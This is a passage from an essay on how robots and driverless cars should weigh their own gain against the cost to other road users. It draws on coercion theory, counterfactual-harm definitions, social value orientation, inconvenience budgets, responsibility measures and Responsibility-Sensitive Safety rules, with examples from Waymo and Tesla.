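Even a perfect description of human driving wouldn't tell us how robots ought to drive. Drivers may cut in because they are late, or because nobody can hold them to account. Sun and colleagues warn that a cost function learned from people may not be the one we want a car to optimise, and suggest that designers might make cars more courteous than human drivers, especially when no passengers are on board. They offer no method for choosing how much weight to give courtesy. Other researchers limit how much worse off a robot may leave people instead of assigning a weight to that harm, but that limit also needs a baseline.

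### Baselines in theories of coercion

Philosophers faced the same problem when they tried to distinguish threats from offers. Most think that threats can coerce people and that ordinary offers can't. Roughly, a threat proposes to make someone worse off if she refuses, and an offer proposes to make her better off if she agrees. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on coercion explains, the two have the same logical form. A robber will hurt a passer-by if and only if she keeps her money, and a salesman will withhold a holiday if and only if his customer doesn't pay. To tell them apart, we compare the outcome the person likes less with what would normally have happened. The passer-by would normally have kept her money unharmed, so the robber is threatening her. The customer wouldn't normally have got a free holiday, so the salesman is making her an offer.

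In a 1969 article that still dominates the debate, Robert Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". "Expected" can mean either what we predict or what we think people owe each other. In *Coercion*, Kiener calls these the statistical and the moral baseline. They differ in Nozick's own example, in which a slave owner who beats his slave every morning says one day that he won't do so tomorrow if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat him. Almost everyone thinks that the slave is coerced.

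Sun and colleagues' third baseline is statistical, based on the last tenth of a second. Far less is at stake on the motorway, but this baseline has the same flaw. Someone who has been treating a person badly can use that treatment as the standard for judging his own next action.

Nozick proposed that when the statistical and moral baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers. Michael Gorr argued that her preferences should always determine the baseline. The encyclopedia objects that people would prefer to get their electricity free, so by that standard a power company that proposes to cut off customers who don't pay their bills is making a coercive threat. The wholly helpful baseline has a similar fault, because it compares the driver's situation with one in which the car does whatever would suit her best, whether or not she has any claim to that.

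David Zimmerman's view suggests a repair for the third baseline. He imagines someone destitute on an island, to whom an employer offers work for a pittance. The job improves her situation. But if she is destitute only because the employer has stopped anyone from building a boat, Zimmerman thinks we should compare the job with what she could have had if he hadn't interfered. For the merge, this means comparing the driver's cost with what it would have been if the car had never crowded her. An engineer could approximate this by starting the baseline from the moment the two cars came near each other. In the worked example, that would lower the third baseline from 13 to 10, and the car would wait.

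Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the usual starting point for later work on coercion, uses a moral baseline. He thinks a proposal coerces someone if it would make her worse off than she ought to be and leaves her no reasonable choice but to give in. A car that edges into a small gap easily meets the second condition, because the driver behind can only brake or risk a collision. Whether it meets the first depends on whether she has a claim to the gap.

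This makes it hard to judge robots by how much worse off they leave people. A baseline without moral assumptions can give absurd results, as it does with the slave owner. A moral baseline avoids them, but we can set one only if we already know how the robot ought to treat people, which is what the comparison was supposed to tell us. Kiener reports that moral definitions of coercion have also been criticised as circular. A moral baseline for robots avoids the circularity only if the person's claims come from somewhere else, such as a rule about right of way.

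The right baseline may depend on what is at issue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer holds this view and thinks that several baselines are useful. A city deciding whether to allow delivery robots on its pavements should compare the pavements with and without them. But when a pedestrian complains about what one robot did, it makes more sense to ask what would have happened if that robot had behaved properly.

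### Harm and failing to help

Two attempts to define harm precisely enough for software run into the same question. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the idea that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They measure the harm as

$$h = \max\big(0,\; U(\text{default action}) - U(\text{actual action})\big)$$

where $U$ is the person's utility, or how well off she is. This is the courtesy term with utilities in place of costs and the default action supplying the baseline. They then subtract a multiple of the harm from her utility and have the software maximise the result. Unlike a courteous car, this software still has a reason to make her better off than the default.

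Their definition also covers uncertainty, which Sun and colleagues leave out by assuming that the planner knows how the driver will respond. Suppose a disease kills half the people who go untreated. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent, half of whom would have lived without it. Both treatments have an 80 per cent survival rate, but the first kills nobody, while a tenth of all patients die because they were given the second. To detect this harm, we have to compare each patient's outcome with what would have happened to that patient without treatment, before taking an average.

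The same applies to a merge. Suppose the baseline is 10, and one plan leaves the driver's cost at 10 for certain while another leaves it at 6 or 14 with equal probability. Her average cost is 10 under both. If the planner averages first and then compares, neither plan incurs a penalty. If it compares case by case, the second plan has an average penalty of 2, because half the time it leaves her 4 worse off. A planner that weighs her expected cost rates the two plans equally, and so does one that uses the wholly helpful baseline. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on outcomes will, after some change in the environment, favour an action that harms someone needlessly.

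They don't provide a general way of choosing the default action. A drug trial compares a drug with no treatment, while a court hearing a negligence claim compares what the doctor did with what the guidelines required. The choice matters most when someone fails to help. If Alice considers giving Bob her golf clubs but keeps them, he is worse off than he might have been, but hardly anyone would say that she harmed him. If she works in a golf shop and keeps clubs that Bob has already paid for, she has harmed him. The wholly helpful baseline treats every failure to help like the second case. In the worked example, it penalises the car for waiting because the car could have held back the van.

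Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility instead of a default action. They count an action as harming someone if it leaves her below that level and if taking it, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one. In their example, a diner who doesn't tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always receive them, but not in a European country where nobody expects a tip.

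Beckers and colleagues object that comparing an action with a default can miss harm. If a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction, the measured harm is zero, because the doctor took the default action and there is no better outcome to compare it with. Similarly, the car in the right-turn simulation follows its default as long as it keeps its speed, so the loss measured against the third baseline is zero however hard she has to brake. Richens and colleagues would answer that, for the allergic patient, the drug should be compared with no treatment. This seems right, but it means choosing the default after seeing what went wrong, and a planner needs it beforehand.

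The list of available actions can matter as much as the default. Beckers and colleagues describe an automated car that detects a stationary vehicle ahead. It would hit the vehicle in eight seconds, and its designers assume that Bob, the driver, needs ten to take control. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob less seriously than hitting the vehicle would have. The manufacturer can argue that the car left him better off, because the only alternative was to do nothing. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved safely. Similarly, a merging car may look considerate if its planner compared only cutting in and waiting, when it could have indicated earlier and let the other driver make room gradually.

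### When somebody else would have done it anyway

The robot-absent baseline can also miss harm that someone else would otherwise have caused. Suppose the robot car cuts off a driver, but if it hadn't, the car behind it would have taken the same gap a second later and made her brake just as hard. She would be no better off with the robot absent, so the courtesy term is zero, even though the robot did cut her off. Richens and colleagues discuss the same problem using an example in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. The fact that Bob would have lost the clubs anyway doesn't excuse Alice.

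Both definitions of harm can deal with this. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that Eve didn't steal the clubs, and ask what would then have happened if Alice hadn't either. Richens and colleagues get the same result by leaving out the effect that Alice's theft had on Eve. Similarly, if Alice steals one dollar from Bob and thereby happens to prevent a thief from taking two, they leave out the effect on the thief, so she has still harmed Bob. But if she shoots him to spare him death by torture, which she can't otherwise prevent, they think the effect on the torturer should count, because it was her reason for shooting. By this reasoning, the fact that a worse driver would have taken the gap doesn't excuse a car that cuts in for convenience, but it can excuse one that cuts in to protect her from that driver.

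Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues have no principled way of deciding which effects to leave out. Richens and colleagues reply with the example of an officer who doesn't swim out to a drowning soldier. One sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But Beckers and colleagues' definition lets us hold fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, and then the officer's staying on the bank counts as harming the soldier. Their definition also requires a search through combinations of facts to hold fixed, which is feasible in a small model but hard to imagine in a planner that deals with continuous speeds and positions ten times a second.

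The problem arises in practice when one company runs many robots. If either of two robot cars would have taken the gap, removing only one doesn't help the driver, so a test that removes them one at a time finds that neither leaves the driver worse off. The routing study removes cars one at a time. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by treating all the robot cars under the same control as a single robot, so the whole fleet is absent from their baseline.

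### The four cases

Measured by cost, the small-gap merge leaves the driver worse off under all three baselines, though the third leaves out some of her loss if the car was already crowding her. The plea delays the pedestrian by a few seconds whether we compare it with an empty pavement, a robot that goes round her, or one that waits behind her.

Whether the slow-down leaves the driver better off depends on what it is compared with. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, she was following the robot car at 20 metres per second and would have preferred 25. Compared with staying behind it at that speed, she gains by moving to the faster lane. But if the robot car hadn't been there and the road ahead was clear, she could have driven at 25 without changing lanes. A wholly helpful car might have sped up or moved over itself. The slow-down therefore helps her in the same way as the job on Zimmerman's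 island, because the car relieves her of a delay that it caused. This doesn't make the manoeuvre wrong, since a car is allowed to drive at 20 metres per second, but its designers can't claim much credit for helping her.

In the false start, the driver usually loses a little time by dropping back, so a courteous car has some reason not to mislead her. But suppose she was about to slow down for her exit anyway. Dropping back then leaves her no worse off under any of the baselines, so the courtesy term is zero however heavily it is weighted. The car will still mislead her if the extra room benefits it at all.

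The theories of coercion don't cover this case either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that giving someone a false warning arguably violates her autonomy but seems different from coercing her. A false start is much like a false warning, since it signals a merge that won't happen.

An engineer who wanted the driver's cost function to include a penalty for being misled would have to add it by hand. Planners usually estimate that function from how people drive, and a driver who never finds out that a car misled her won't drive any differently because of it. To add the penalty, the engineer must already have decided that misleading her is bad even when she loses nothing by it.

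## Should the cost to other people be weighed against the robot's gain or capped?

Even when everyone agrees on a baseline, and so on how much the driver behind loses from a merge, we still need to decide how large a loss the car's gain can justify. A weight, such as the courtesy weight, sets an exchange rate between her loss and the car's gain, so a large enough gain justifies any loss. A cap forbids losses above a limit, however much the car would gain. For example, a weight of 1 would allow a merge in which she loses 6 and the car gains 10, but a cap of 5 would forbid it.

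| Merge | Car's gain from cutting in | Driver's loss | With the weight | With the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary small gap | 3 | 4 | Waits | Cuts in |
| Passenger about to miss an exit | 50 | 40 | Cuts in | Waits |

In the second merge, the driver has to brake very hard so that the passenger can avoid a long detour. Raising the weight to 2 would make the car wait, but it would still cut in for any gain above 80. A cap, by contrast, ignores the size of the car's gain, so it lets the car cut in when the driver loses 4 and the car gains 3, or even almost nothing. An engineer can use both, so that the car cuts in only if its gain outweighs the driver's loss and her loss is within the cap.

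A cap on the human driver's expected loss would not keep her safe, so danger needs a separate limit. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that she brakes, at a loss of 4, and a 1 per cent chance that she doesn't, at a loss of 60. Her expected loss is 4.56, so a cap of 5 allows the merge despite the risk of a near-collision.

Caps also need exceptions. If the car's passenger is having a heart attack, most people would accept that other drivers may have to brake fairly hard. Sometimes every available plan exceeds the cap. Engineers often handle this by letting the planner exceed the cap at a heavy penalty, which in effect replaces the cap with a very large weight.

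A robot that ranks disturbances in a strict order of priority can always choose a plan. *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions* (2026) assigns levels to places a robot might disturb, such as the area around a resting patient. The planner compares routes at the highest level first, and uses lower levels and route length only to break ties. If every route disturbs someone, the robot takes the route that disturbs people least at the highest level it can't avoid. The drawback is that it will take a detour of any length to avoid travelling one more metre through a higher-level area.

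### Social value orientation

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how much someone values another person's reward compared with her own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, made it part of a planner for driverless cars. They express it as an angle $\varphi$, which mixes a driver's own reward $r_1$ with another driver's reward $r_2$:

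$$g_1 = \cos(\varphi)\, r_1 + \sin(\varphi)\, r_2$$

A driver at 0° is egoistic, and one at 90° is altruistic, caring only about the other driver's reward. A driver at 45° is prosocial and counts both rewards equally. One at −45° is competitive and counts the other driver's loss as her own gain.

When $\varphi$ is between −90° and 90°, dividing the score by $\cos\varphi$ gives $r_1 + \tan(\varphi)\, r_2$ without changing which plan scores best, so $\tan\varphi$ is the weight on $r_2$. In the ordinary merge in the table, the car waits if $\tan\varphi$ exceeds 0.75, or an angle of about 37°. Unlike the courtesy term, the formula also rewards a prosocial car for making the other driver better off.

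Schwarting and colleagues used recordings of 92 merges on a US highway to test how well the angle predicts human driving. In their baseline model, each driver treated the others as moving obstacles. A model in which drivers responded to each other but were all egoistic reduced the error in predicted positions by 5 per cent. Estimating each driver's angle as the merge went on reduced it by 25 per cent. Merging drivers were also more competitive than the others.

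None of this determines what the car's own angle should be. Schwarting and colleagues say that a prosocial angle may be desirable, but that the user could also set the angle, or the car could become more competitive when merging. Human drivers may also become more competitive when they merge, but that is when the driver behind most needs the car to consider her interests.

In *SocialDriveGen*, which generates simulated traffic for testing driverless cars, Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make two criticisms of the method. The first is that a single angle can't distinguish a reckless driver, who cares little about anyone including himself, from a selfish one. The second is that drivers generally can't see what other drivers are trying to achieve, so they can realistically consider only others' safety and comfort. Their own formula therefore leaves out the other driver's goals. A car using it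 could take into account how hard another driver has to brake, but would ignore her need to take the next exit.

### Interfering as little as possible

A robot can avoid estimating what people want by trying to leave them alone. In Schaefer, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Neural Network Gradients within Trajectory Optimization for Proactive Human-Robot Interactions*, a neural network makes two predictions of each pedestrian's movements, one that ignores the robot and one that takes its plan into account. The planner then adds a penalty for interference:

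$$J_{\text{int}} = -\sum_{k}\sum_{i} \log p_R^k(\bar{u}_i^k)$$

Here $\bar{u}_i^k$ is one typical way pedestrian $k$ would move without the robot, and $p_R^k$ measures how likely that movement is given the robot's plan. The penalty is large when the plan makes her usual movements unlikely.

This penalizes influence, in the broad sense, even when it helps the person. A car that held back a van so that a driver could keep her speed would incur a penalty for changing how she drove. The penalty also measures changes in movement, not hardship. A robot that frightens someone who walks on as before incurs no penalty. A sidestep counts the same for a jogger as for a man on crutches.

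Schaefer and colleagues weigh interference with people against the robot's gain but treat safety as a constraint. When a collision becomes a real danger, the robot may choose only movements that would avoid one for the next second even if people were trying to cause it. The planner can break this rule, but doing so incurs a heavy penalty.

In simulated crowds of two, six and ten pedestrians, the method interfered less with pedestrians than three other planners did. The robot sometimes waited for a pedestrian to pass instead of making a long detour. Even with ten pedestrians, it stayed about a metre from the nearest one, while under the other planners it came as close as 10 centimetres. No real people took part, and the measure of interference relied on predicted movements.

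### A budget for the robot's inconvenience

Geldenbott and Leung do use a cap, but it limits what the robot gives up. They object that courtesy terms and social value orientation put no limit on how much a robot sacrifices for other people, so it may freeze or start moving backwards. Their planner compares the cost $c$ of the robot's path $\tau$ with the cost of its ideal path, the one it would take if nobody else were there:

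$$\frac{c(\tau) - c(\tau_{\text{ideal}})}{c(\tau_{\text{ideal}})} \leq \beta$$

$\beta$ is the inconvenience budget. It was 0.2 in the paper's tests, so the robot could accept a path up to 20 per cent more costly than the ideal one.

In the small-gap merge, this budget would rule out waiting, which is the considerate option. Changing lanes on an empty road has a cost of 5 to the car, so the car may accept a cost of at most 6, but waiting has a cost of 8. If cutting in and waiting are its only two plans, the car has to cut in, however high the cost to the driver. Waiting would require a budget of at least 0.6.

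The planner assumes that the person has a budget too, so it doesn't count on her giving up more than that, but this assumption doesn't stop her from giving up more in reality. The planner also treats collision avoidance as a soft constraint, with a penalty for coming too close, while the budget is a hard limit. If no path meets both, the robot keeps to its budget and comes closer than it should. Geldenbott and Leung say that engineers can add a separate safety filter.

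They tested the planner in simulations in which a robot and a person approached each other almost head-on, and compared it with four other planners. With one of these, the robot moved aside so late that the person had to swerve sharply. With another, the robot froze and left the person to do most of the avoiding, so stopping is not always considerate. With the new planner, the robot and the person stayed more than a metre apart and shared the effort more evenly. However, the new planner differed from its closest competitor in several ways, including its preference for turning early, so the results don't show how much the budget contributed.

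We could instead cap the percentage by which the robot raises a person's costs. But a percentage cap protects people less if they already have difficulty. Suppose crossing a square has a cost of 10 for one pedestrian and 50 for another, who walks with difficulty. A cap of 20 per cent lets the robot add 2 to the first person's cost and 10 to the second's. A fixed limit on the added cost would be fairer.

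### Measuring who gave way

Evenly shared effort is hard to measure, because people adapt so readily that an inconsiderate robot may cause few collisions. Wenzel and Probst (2025), in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, simulated a robot and a person walking towards each other from 20 metres apart and scored the encounters on ten common measures of speed, smoothness, distance and predicted collision. The measures of distance and predicted collision were exactly the same whether only the robot or only the person gave way. The closest distance, for instance, was 1.18 metres in both cases. The robot scored better on smoothness when it walked straight at the person, because it never had to turn or brake.

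Their alternative, called responsibility, measures how much each of the two did to resolve the conflict. At each moment, they calculate how close the robot and the person would come if both kept their present speed and direction. If that distance is $d$ and the two bodies have radii $r_1$ and $r_2$, the potential for conflict is

$$CP = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{r_1 + r_2}\right)$$

The conflict is 1 when the robot and the person are heading straight for each other and 0 when they would just miss. When one of the two changes course, Wenzel and Probst calculate what the conflict would have been without that change and credit the one that turned with the difference. Suppose both radii are half a metre. The robot turns, which raises $d$ from 0 to 0.4 metres and lowers the conflict from 1 to 0.6. The person then turns enough to remove the rest. The robot's responsibility is 40 per cent and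 the person's is 60 per cent.

Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), in *Responsibility and Engagement*, add a second measure, engagement, for how much each agent's movements made the conflict worse. They also give the conflict more weight as the closest encounter approaches, over 12 seconds. They attribute the conflict's growth to time if both agents simply walk on, and they do the same with any conflict that nobody resolves.

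In one test, a robot met two people walking towards it. When it passed both on the same side, and that was the better side, it took 57 per cent of the responsibility with the first person and had no conflict with the second. When it forced its way between them, it took 41 per cent with the first and 25 per cent with the second, and its swerve to avoid the first person accounted for 56 per cent of its conflict with the second. In another test, robots crossed a ten-metre square among 20 simulated people. A robot that ignored everyone left them about 99 per cent of the work of avoiding collisions. One that reacted only within a metre typically did 3 per cent of the work, and one that used the same avoidance rule as the people did 33 per cent.

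Probst and colleagues warn that these numbers don't directly measure whether a robot behaved well. When a robot overtakes a slow walker from behind, she takes no responsibility for avoiding it, but she does nothing wrong because she can't see it. If she has to jump out of its way, her responsibility is 100 per cent and the robot's behaviour is unacceptable. They acknowledge that someone who reacts early gets less credit than someone who reacts late, and that they have yet to compare the values with how real people share this responsibility.

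Applied to cars, the measures show that in both the merge and the false start, the car creates a conflict that the driver resolves by dropping back. They don't show that one movement was a bluff. They also don't detect the plea if the robot and the pedestrian are both standing still, because the two aren't about to collide.

### Twenty seconds for one, one second for thirty

These measures compare two parties at a time, but a merge into dense traffic can delay a whole line of cars. For example, a merge might save the merging car's passenger 20 seconds and delay 30 other drivers by one second each.

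Most planners that consider several people add up their losses. Schaefer and colleagues sum the interference over all pedestrians. In *SocialTraj* (2025), which uses social value orientation to predict movement, the "other" reward is the total for all surrounding agents. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) uses the orientation angle to mix a vehicle's own delay with the extra delay it causes everyone else, and *Learn2Drive* (2025) describes its aim as the collective benefit of the whole traffic stream. A car that adds up losses compares the drivers' 30 seconds with the passenger's 20, and waits if its courtesy weight is above two-thirds. A small change in the software, such as using the drivers' average loss or considering only the driver directly behind, would make the car compare 20 seconds with 1 and merge.

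Adding up the time people lose treats 30 people losing a second each as equal to one person losing 30 seconds. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern argue in *Quantifying Harm* (2022) that summing expected harm over individuals can give counterintuitive or inappropriate answers. For example, a sum could justify forcing a cyclist off the road if it saved enough drivers a second each.

We could instead compare each person's loss separately. If the car waits, its passenger can complain about losing 20 seconds. If it merges, nobody can complain about losing more than one second, so it should merge. A cap of two seconds per person also allows the merge. But both rules would still allow it if 3,000 drivers lost a second each, even though the car would be taking 50 minutes of other people's time to save its passenger 20 seconds.

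The comparison also changes if we judge a company's policy instead of a single merge. Suppose its cars make 1,000 such merges a day, each for a different passenger, and the losses fall evenly on 1,000 regular drivers. Each driver loses 30 seconds a day and each passenger gains 20. Even if we compare individuals one by one, the drivers have the stronger complaint. If the drivers and the passengers are the same 1,000 people, everyone loses a net 10 seconds a day. A cap on each merge would not prevent this, so a company would also need to limit the total time its fleet takes from each person over a day or a month.

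In a simulation of the German city of Ingolstadt, *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* found that when 40 per cent of vehicles were driverless and chose routes selfishly, other vehicles' travel times rose by 1.7 per cent. The rise was 1.1 per cent when the driverless cars took account of their effect on everyone else. On a half-hour journey, that is a delay of about 20 seconds instead of 31, a difference few drivers would notice on any one day. The driverless cars also saved time by taking others into account. But when they gave other people's time too much weight, human drivers gained further while the driverless cars and the traffic as a whole did worse.

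### Who ends up giving way

Planners that predict people's reactions tend to impose on those who give way most readily. In a left turn simulated by Schwarting and colleagues, the car waits for two egoistic drivers and turns in front of an altruistic one, who slows down for it. This is efficient, and safer than turning in front of someone who won't yield. But repeated across a city, it puts considerate people at a disadvantage for being considerate. A planner that adds up everyone's losses won't correct this, because the total is the same whoever bears them.

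Asking the most of people who can give way most easily is easier to justify, but planners often assume that everyone finds it equally easy. The simulated person in Geldenbott and Leung's tests has the same limits on speed, acceleration and turning as the robot. Schaefer and colleagues' model allows pedestrians to reach 2.5 metres per second and to change speed and direction instantly. A planner with such a model might rely on a woman with a walking frame to sidestep quickly, or on a wheelchair user to move over where the only free space is below the kerb.

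Equal shares of responsibility aren't necessarily fair either. The measure records how much a movement reduced the conflict, not how hard it was to make. If the robot and the woman with the walking frame each account for half of the reduction, she has probably made much more than half of the effort that matters.

### Who sets the numbers, and what can a robot know?

Each method leaves a number for somebody to choose and requires facts about a stranger that the robot may not have.

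| Method | What somebody has to set | What the robot or its evaluator has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Social value orientation | The angle | What the person values |
| Minimal interference | The weight on interference | How she would have moved without the robot |
| Inconvenience budget | How much convenience the robot may give up | Where she is going |
| Responsibility and engagement | What share is fair in the situation | Which of her movements were reactions to the robot |

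Letting the passenger choose is convenient but gives the decision to the person who gains from the merge. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns a user's instructions into weights for a car's planner, and notes that translating what people want into numbers is inherently difficult. A passenger who says she is in a hurry might not realise that her instruction also affects how the car treats the driver behind.

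Passengers may be less selfish than this suggests. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked a representative sample of Germans how driverless cars should manoeuvre in everyday traffic, and found them willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users. But people may be more generous in a survey than when they are late for work, and we can't infer from their willingness to share risk how many seconds of delay they would accept. According to *Goodness behind a wheel*, some researchers want to combine ordinary people's moral intuitions with expert judgement when choosing the ethical settings of driverless cars. That would give bystanders a say, but it doesn't settle what to do when the public and the experts disagree.

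A cap is easier to apply when the robot knows little about the people it meets. To weigh a person's loss against its own gain, the robot needs an estimate of the loss that it can compare with the gain, whereas under a cap it only has to check that the loss is below the limit. Designers could calculate that loss as if every pedestrian found it hard to step aside. The robot would then not have to infer from someone's walk whether she is disabled, but it would often wait for people who would hardly have minded moving.

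## Do traffic rules and customs of courtesy settle what a robot may do?

Drivers who quarrel over a gap usually argue about whose turn it was rather than how many seconds each of them lost. Rules and customs about turns could establish what the driver behind had a claim to before the robot arrived, which a weight or a cap does not. The robot would also not have to guess how much a stranger minds braking, because a car can check who has priority at a junction without knowing anything about the people there.

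### What people predict and what they accept

The claim that a merge is acceptable if the driver behind expected it is ambiguous, because "expected" can mean two things, as it could in Nozick's baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) explains how the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri separates the two senses. Someone has an empirical expectation if she believes that enough people follow a rule, and a normative expectation if she believes that enough people think she ought to follow it, and perhaps that they may punish her if she doesn't.

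Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, illustrates the difference with traffic. An American driver keeps to the right because he predicts that others will, and he would switch to the left if they all did. But he may wait at a red light even when he could run it safely and without getting into trouble, because he defers to other drivers' view that running it is wrong.

A driver who has watched many robot cars cut in will predict that the next one will too, whether or not she believes anyone accepts it. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, offers a real example. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which it needed to do to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. He said that cars that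 are too passive become disruptive. According to electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025), the cars now hesitate less, pass obstacles more closely and overtake more quickly.

WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that Waymo also says assertive driving makes its cars more predictable. That is a benefit, since a car that stops and starts for no visible reason is hard to plan around. But in the same report, William Riggs, an engineering professor, describes a Waymo car creeping forward at a crossing while a pedestrian was still on it. If every Waymo did this, pedestrians would soon expect it, but they could still object that they shouldn't have to hurry at a crossing.

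Human drivers break some traffic laws in ways that everyone expects. One example is the "California stop", the familiar but illegal habit of slowing down at a stop sign without quite stopping. Electrive notes that the Wall Street Journal has given examples of Waymo cars doing the same.

Normative expectations are a better guide than predictions, but a large fleet of robot cars could change these expectations too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary community of strictly honest people into which a large group of thieves moves. People stop expecting honesty, then see no reason to be honest themselves, and the norm disappears. If enough robot cars cut in, drivers might stop making room for each other and eventually assume that nobody minds. The company could then say that its cars only do what everyone accepts, but the cars would have helped create that acceptance,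 just as the baseline let a car crowd a driver first and then counted the crowding as normal.

People can also be wrong about what others accept. The encyclopedia describes a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Similarly, drivers could all dislike being cut off while each believes that everyone else accepts it as normal. So a company that surveys the public should ask people both what they themselves find acceptable and what they think is normal.

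### Right of way and safe distance

A written rule has the advantage that it still applies when people break it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) translates the legal duty of care into mathematics. This duty requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The paper's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalises five common-sense rules. A car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or take right of way that others don't give. It must be careful where it can't see well, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

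The model starts from a safe distance between two cars in the same lane. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it reasonably might. The driver behind takes a moment to respond, during which she may even be accelerating, and then brakes firmly until she stops. The distance is safe if she doesn't hit the car in front:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

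Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, $b_r$ is the minimum braking we can demand of the rear car, and $b_f$ is the maximum braking it must allow for in the front car.

For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The driver behind takes one second to respond, during which she might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and then brakes at 5.5 metres per second squared. The car in front might brake at 8. She needs 65 metres to stop and the car in front needs 25, so the safe distance is 40 metres.

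A robot car changing lanes has to leave at least this distance in front of her. If the gap is shorter and the car gets too close to her lane, under the model it must stop moving sideways. If the gap is long enough, the car may move in, and she then becomes responsible for keeping her distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions would occur if everybody followed the rules and kept within the assumed limits on braking and acceleration.

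Somebody has to choose those limits, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should do it, because the limits determine what each road user may assume about the others. If a designer assumed that the car in front could stop instantly, every driver would have to leave as much room as for a stationary car, and traffic could hardly flow.

The principle that right of way is given, not taken, mainly limits the person who has priority. Having priority does not excuse a robot for a collision it could have avoided. Suppose a car is stuck in the middle of a junction after its light has turned red. A driver approaching on green has priority, but she must stop if she has enough room. Similarly, a car must brake for a pedestrian who walks out against the lights if it is far enough away to stop. If he steps out when the car is too close to stop and it hits him, the car is not responsible.

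RSS allows a good deal of pushing in, even though the principle sounds as if it forbids that too. A car without priority may join a main road as long as drivers already on that road can stop in time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this permission crucial in dense traffic. They reject the idea that being careful means never affecting other road users, because a car that waited for a gap in which nobody had to adjust would block the road. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) lists this as a sixth rule, that a car should not wait forever for a perfect gap. So a gap can be safe under RSS even if the driver behind has to brake to avoid hitting the merging car, as long as she can do so in time.

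### Lawful but rude

If the merging car is travelling at only 8 metres per second while the driver behind is still doing 20, the formula requires 61 metres instead of 40. If the car moves in just over 61 metres ahead of her, it respects the safe distance, but she has to start braking almost at once and lose more than half her speed. Most people would call this rude if the car could have waited three seconds for her to pass. The formula ensures that she can avoid a crash, but it doesn't take into account how much she has to slow down.

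The other driving cases can also satisfy the model. In the slow-down, the leading car may brake at any time, but no harder than the assumed maximum, and the driver behind has to adjust. In the false start, a car that has left a safe gap may edge over and then go back. A traffic code could also ban needless braking and misleading movements, but someone would then have to decide which braking was needless.

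*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) says RSS requires cars to avoid aggressive driving but lets them drive assertively. It calls this distinction "fundamentally social" because it depends on what a particular society accepts. If that is right, the rules rely on custom to determine whether the small-gap merge is assertive or aggressive, which is the point in dispute.

Tesla's "Mad Max" driver-assistance mode shows what a rule can and can't deal with. In the October 2025 release note, quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, Tesla promised higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than in the existing "Hurry" setting. Some drivers said cars in this mode could exceed the speed limit. The US road-safety regulator replied that the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle and obeying traffic safety laws, according to Claims Journal's *Agency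 Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025).

That is a clear answer about speeding. It doesn't help with the lane changes, each of which could be lawful and leave a safe distance, even if a dozen other drivers had to adjust so that one could arrive sooner. MotorBiscuit reports that Tesla reposted a driver's recommendation of the mode to anyone "running late". People sometimes forgive a driver who pushes in because he is late, but they would be less forgiving if he did it every morning, which a permanent setting makes easy. (The regulator was also investigating 58 reports about Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, including 14 crashes. These concern the software in general, so they don't show that this mode is more dangerous than the others.)

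### Courtesy as a form of respect

A lawful merge may still be rude, and the philosopher Sarah Buss (1999) argues in *Appearing Respectful* that rudeness is a moral failing. In her view, we acknowledge people's dignity indirectly when we let their interests and goals limit what we do. We acknowledge it directly when we treat them politely, because we show them that we regard them as people whose interests count. Buss thinks that respect requires both.

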